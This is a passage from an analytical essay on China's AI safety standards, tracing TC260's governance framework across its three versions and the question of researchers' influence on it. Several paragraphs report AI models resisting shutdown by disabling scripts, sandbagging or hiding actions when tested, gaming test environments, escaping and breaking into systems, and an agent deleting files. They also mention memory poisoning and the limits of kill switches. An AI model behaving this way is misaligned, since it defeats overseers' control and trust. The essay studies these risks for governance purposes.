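The text is harder to connect to a person. ISO does not normally print editors' names in its standards, and BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for comment without identifying who made it. Tang's position in the group is not evidence that he wrote any of the text.

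The finished text is also the work of an international committee. AI Standards Hub dates the project from August 2021 to April 2024, and ISO/IEC's 2023 draft came from a working group of a committee whose secretariat is American. The definition of controllability comes from an earlier ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology. The proposal's introduction singled out deep neural networks, whose behaviour people cannot fully explain, as a source of uncertainty, but the published introduction refers instead to "some characteristics of AI systems". The proposal also referred to safety for "end-users", to which the final text adds "other persons", which would include a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

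China's role in such work depends on relatively few people. At the 2023 meeting, the Chinese committee announced that it would remove 42 of the 85 experts registered for international work because they were inactive. The committee also gave priority to making Chinese chips, servers and AI software work together, because China was promoting domestic products. So it was working on *kekong* in the national sense at least as hard as on *kekong* in the sense used in TS 8200.

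Academic influence is easier to see in the committee's work on trustworthiness. According to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*, Xue Yunzhi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software leads the group, with deputies from three companies. The group's achievements include a 2018 association standard for assessing deep-learning algorithms. A national standard on the same subject followed only in 2025, when language models had already replaced image classifiers as the main concern. The committee has also been preparing a national standard with general rules for trustworthiness, based on a 2023 association standard. Its later plans include adopting international standards faster, converting Chinese standards into international ones and taking leadership roles in trustworthiness (SESEC, 2025).

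### Generative AI and loss of control

China's first three national standards on the security of generative AI took effect in November 2025. One sets basic requirements for services such as chatbots, and the other two cover training data and the people who label it. The standard for services grew out of requirements that TC260 drafted in 2023. Under that draft, at least 90 per cent of a sample of a model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

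The second refusal limit is sensible because it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The harmless questions have to include some about China's political system, history and culture, where a nervous company would be most tempted to make its model refuse. If TC260's questions were similar to those put to the RealSafe-R1 models, all five models would have failed by refusing too many harmless questions.

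Observers have called these standards a response to present harms, and the list of 31 risks that Alex Colville examined supports this view. It covers violations of core socialist values, followed by discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It does not include models deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown.

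The planning documents had the same emphasis. A TC260 working group's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), a white paper on AI security standards, lists online ideology, data and personal information as the areas where generative AI had brought new risks. Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang and Xi'an Jiaotong universities helped compile it, along with CESI, Huawei, Alibaba and others. Some universities whose scientists warn about loss of control therefore contributed to a document with other priorities, though probably through different people.

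CAICT's expanded benchmark of February 2026, AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, covers deception, loss of control and self-awareness as well as present harms. CAICT's white paper had advised caution about general AI more than four years earlier.

Some of the new subjects are readier for testing than others. Evaluators already have tests for dishonesty, such as MASK, and Zeng's group has shown one way to measure whether a model stops on command. "Self-awareness" first needs a definition. It could mean consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure. If it means that a model can tell when it is being tested, evaluators can mix test questions with ordinary requests and see how well the model separates them. CAICT would do well to start with this ability, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in all the other tests.

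## The AI Safety Governance Framework and who shaped it

TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator, uses the AI Safety Governance Framework to set out the dangers it wants standards to address. It has published a new version every September since 2024, during the regulator's annual cybersecurity week. The voluntary framework lists risks, matches them with countermeasures and advises developers and users. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may still treat it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

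The framework is also a plan for future standards. In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. Some of those on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster.

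| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Explainability and robustness | Inherent risks | Countermeasures include explainability and adversarial training | Inherent risks, in nearly the same words as in 2024 |
| Loss of control | The last of 26 risks | A principle of its own, and a derivative risk | A principle of its own, a derivative risk, and partly an inherent one |
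| Principles for trustworthy AI | None | A new appendix, with human control first | An appendix, after a longer one on agents |

Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks from its use. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and heavy energy use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on what people use a system for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it.

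### Explainability and robustness

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists poor explainability first among the inherent risks of AI. TC260 describes deep learning as a black or grey box whose outputs nobody can predict or trace, which makes it hard to fix faults quickly or establish who was responsible. It attributes poor robustness to the size and non-linearity of neural networks. Non-linearity means that a small change in the input can have a disproportionate effect on the output. TC260 counts changing surroundings as well as malicious interference as threats to robustness, so it would include a road sign half covered in snow, which CAICT's definition of stability would exclude.

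The remedies TC260 proposed had little substance. It called on developers to keep improving explainability until they could clearly explain a system's internal structure and reasoning, "accurately reflecting the process" behind its outputs. Researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University have worked on parts of this problem for years without solving it. TC260 recommended secure development standards for robustness.

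Two years later, TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) described both risks in almost the same way. The descriptions apply equally well to a 2018 image classifier and a 2026 agent, which may be why they didn't need to change.

### Loss of control moves up the list

Version 1.0 listed "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. TC260 wrote that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. In a table at the end that matched risks with countermeasures, the technical countermeasure for this one was to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and similar sectors with emergency controls. These might help a hospital deal with a faulty program but would do little about one that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

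TC260 gave more useful advice to the people who run AI in those sectors. It advised them to keep the AI under human authorisation, be ready to return to manual methods after an accident, and record when someone overruled it. These records could also reveal over-trust, because if staff in a busy office never overruled a system in a year, they had stopped checking it unless the system was extremely good.

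Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap". The first item in the new appendix on trustworthy AI is that people must keep the final authority over decisions, Sheehan and Singer report. Version 2.0 also includes circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations.

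A circuit breaker trips by itself when a measurement crosses a limit, whereas a button depends on a person to notice the danger. The office agent that deleted the contracts would have been too fast for a person to stop with a button, but a breaker could have stopped it when it tried to delete a whole folder. Neither device determines who has the final authority if the employee wants the agent to continue and the company or the regulator wants it to stop. Both also rely on the system not interfering with them.

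TC260 questions that assumption in version 3.0. A box in the text describes models that were told to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Other models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Still others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems. TC260 cites industry reports but does not name the models. The break-ins resemble incidents involving Claude that Anthropic (September 2026) described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

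TC260 classes this behaviour as an inherent risk, alongside poor safety training and hallucination (making false statements). It therefore treats refusal to shut down as a fault in existing models that engineers can test for, while a more complete escape from human control remains a derivative risk. The change also fills the gap in the OpenClaw warnings of March 2026, because TC260 now says that a model may break rules to complete a task.

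### Agents and self-improvement

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 warns more broadly that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, meaning that each improvement helps to produce the next. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of development will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them. In the introduction to the principles, TC260 adds that China should study common rules for catastrophic risks, although promoting innovation remains the first priority, as it was in 2024.

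The principle on preventing loss of control now specifically mentions agents. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control at all times. The appendix on managing agents' risks takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with two for the principles of trustworthy AI. TC260 divides the risks into four groups: identity and permissions, planning, the use of tools, and memory. Memory is a much smaller risk in ordinary chatbots. For instance, an attacker who plants a false note in an agent's long-term memory may influence a payment the agent makes weeks later.

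Chinese regulators are not yet equipped to check all this. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the regulator, says China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Without such tests, the outside bodies would have little to verify.

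### Evidence of influence

Many passages in the framework resemble earlier statements by Chinese researchers, but resemblance alone is weak evidence that those researchers shaped it. A claim of influence is more convincing if the researcher or a close colleague was one of the drafters, if the text contains one of the researcher's specific ideas, not just the same wording, and if no other source explains the passage equally well.

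The word "endogenous" (*neisheng*, 内生) shows why these tests matter. TC260 uses it for the class of risks that the framework's English version calls "inherent". Wu Jiangxing is the Chinese scientist most closely associated with the word, and the drafters share his premise that technical flaws are unavoidable. But Wu is best known for using it to describe a kind of protection, in which differently built components vote, rather than a kind of risk.

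Version 1.0 does not include voting among its countermeasures. The closest it comes is a call for more varied suppliers, to reduce dependence on any one of them. In version 3.0, TC260 treats mixed computing hardware as a way for security problems to spread, while Wu relies on it to contain them. The endogenous class also includes foreign export controls on chips and software, although these have nothing to do with a system's internal structure. Here TC260 treats a lack of national *kekong*, or independence from foreign suppliers, as a safety risk of AI itself.

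The word may also have come from other sources. Gui Changni (2024), of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, used it in an article on AI governance to cover technical, application and basic characteristics. Gui recommended self-discipline by producers, supervision by users, and regulation. *Neisheng* is also an ordinary word for anything that arises inside a system, and Chinese economists use it in their term for "endogenous growth".

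A rough calculation shows how little the word proves. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that Wu influenced the framework. If he did, the word was certain to appear, and if he did not, the drafters still had an 80 per cent chance of choosing it. Finding the word then raises the chance of influence only to 24 per cent:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 0.24$$

A requirement for components to vote would be much stronger evidence of Wu's influence. If the requirement had a 50 per cent chance of appearing with that influence and a 2 per cent chance without it, finding it would raise the probability of influence from 20 to 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values.

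### Closer matches

Zhang Bo, the senior author of the third-generation AI proposal, has a better claim than Wu to have shaped the framework. In 2024 TC260 said only that hallucination is when a model presents something untrue as fact. By 2026 it also gave a cause, saying that models fit a complex world using limited data, that the theory machines need to perceive and understand still awaits a breakthrough, and that judgements based on statistics cannot be completely reliable. This explanation is close to the argument Zhang and his colleagues made in 2020, so the overlap is an idea rather than just a word. But the passage omits explicit knowledge, the remedy that distinguished Zhang's proposal from other criticism of deep learning. Gary Marcus and other Western critics had made the same diagnosis, and no public record shows that a member of Zhang's group helped draft the passage.

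The closest match in wording is between Zheng Nanning's July 2025 warning about self-improving AI and the preface to version 3.0, which TC260 published 14 months later. The drafters probably knew his views, since they work for the state and he had lectured to the Politburo. But the British mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines in 1965, and by 2026 the idea was common in discussions of AI worldwide. It is plausible that Zheng influenced the preface, but he and the drafters may simply have used the same familiar phrase.

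Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists may have influenced the framework's description of loss of control through their joint statements with foreign colleagues. Two of the dangers behind their Beijing red lines of March 2024, self-copying and power-seeking, appeared in version 1.0 six months later, and version 3.0 covers two more, deception and self-improvement. The list is fairly specific for a government-guided document, but Western researchers had discussed all four dangers for years. Several of those researchers also helped write the Beijing statement, so the Chinese signatories would share the credit for any influence it had on TC260.

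Self-awareness, which TC260 listed among the dangers in 2024, has a more Chinese history. Jiang quotes a similar passage from version 2.0. The drafters may have taken the idea from the Chinese debate about strong AI, which often centred on consciousness, although it is also common in films about robots.

The demand for human control has too many possible sources to attribute to any one of them. TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which also called for human control. So did the earlier norms from Xue Lan's expert committee, where a researcher did have a seat. But the European Union's 2019 guidelines had already listed human oversight as their first requirement.

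Much of the framework's general vocabulary can also be traced to foreign documents. NIST lists security, resilience and explainability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar, which is close to one-click control. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that version 2.0 responded to internationally shared concepts such as trustworthy AI. Hong had reason to stress how well China fits in with other countries, but a Chinese scholar was still pointing to a source outside Chinese research.

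### Seats at the table

Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 list leading research laboratories and universities, state technical bodies, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Researchers therefore had some part in the work, but a university's name does not show who took part or what they proposed. Its contribution may have been months of drafting or a few comments on a late version.

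The official announcement of version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), gives even less detail. It names only two of the organisations that helped to draft the framework, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's centre for data and technical support, both of which are state bodies. It mentions the research institutes and companies that took part only as a group.

Other Chinese documents identify their drafters more clearly. CAICT's AI safety framework, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues, 2020), lists every member of the drafting group and the organisations behind it, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering and RealAI. People close to the Tsinghua group therefore took part in the drafting, but at CAICT rather than TC260, and four years before TC260's first version.

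Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory now has the clearest academic role at TC260. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced an AI safety working group, WG9, with Zhou as chair. A group on emerging technologies, including quantum computing, had previously handled most of this work. The four vice-chairs of WG9 all come from bodies close to the state. AI Safety in China lists them as Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of a police ministry research institute and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, where Gui also works.

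It is harder to find his ideas in the group's programme. At the first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services in which AI behaves like a person
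- agents
- safeguards for models
- data security and personal information

TC260 almost certainly did not draw up this list in the four days after Zhou spoke, and it had begun work on grading the previous September. Agents and safeguards are close to his laboratory's research, but they were obvious subjects that spring, when OpenClaw was in the news. The list does not include the red and yellow lines his laboratory uses for extreme risks, or his proposal that safety and capability should advance together.

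In May the group discussed 16 proposed standards, and on 18 July it met at Zhou's laboratory for its third full meeting of the year. Members discussed national standards and safety rules for using AI in several industries, and standards in six fields would soon go out for public comment, according to a report on the news site Sina. This is fast progress for a group less than four months old, but rules for particular industries are only distantly related to the frontier risks that Zhou raised in March. A standard that required developers to test for scheming and to act at an early-warning threshold would be much better evidence of his influence, since his laboratory already works this way.

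### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides the framework, launches it at its own event and publishes it on its own website. Researchers contribute at the regulator's invitation, and it can accept the ideas that suit it and ignore the rest. An idea's inclusion may therefore show only that officials already agreed with it.

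The record of binding rules supports this view. The main reason for them so far has been to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect that to change soon. The first standards to follow the framework covered labelling AI-generated content, not explainability or loss of control. Labels are much easier to require because engineers know how to add them, whereas nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will not resist being shut down. The parts of the framework closest to academics' concerns are therefore the least likely to become law in the near future.

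Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* states the sceptics' view most directly. The article, written by a close observer of Chinese technology policy when version 2.0 appeared, says that academics still debate AI governance intensely but that much of this debate seems to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". On this account, the regulator had grown cautious about new binding laws and instead used TC260's yearly updates to maintain its influence.

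This is a judgement about AI governance in general, and it predates WG9. Technical details may be a partial exception. A regulator can decide without help that AI must respect socialist values, but needs specialists to explain what an adversarial example is or how a model might hide its abilities during a test. The framework has described such subjects more precisely with each version. Someone with technical knowledge must have supplied the details, but it could just as easily have been a well-read engineer at a state institute as an academician.

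### From the state to the laboratory

Influence also runs from the state to researchers. In version 1.0, TC260 called for research into explainability from the perspectives of learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction. It also called for more safety specialists in fields including brain-inspired intelligence, Zeng Yi's subject. The State Council had listed many of the same topics in its 2017 plan, and the National Natural Science Foundation later funded research on explainable AI. When a researcher and a standards committee use the same language, both may be repeating an older government instruction.

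This may be how "endogenous" spread. Zhou called for research on *neisheng anquan* ten months after TC260 had organised its first framework around inherent risks. He could have taken the word from Wu, from TC260 or from general use. A scientist who hopes for public money has reason to describe his work in the regulator's terms, even if he would have done the same work anyway.

Standards can influence research more than vocabulary does. If WG9's standards become the next benchmarks, laboratories will probably train their models to satisfy them, much as Shanghai AI Laboratory matched SafeWork-R1's safety verifier to existing benchmarks. Both the training and the tests would then miss any risk that the drafters leave out.
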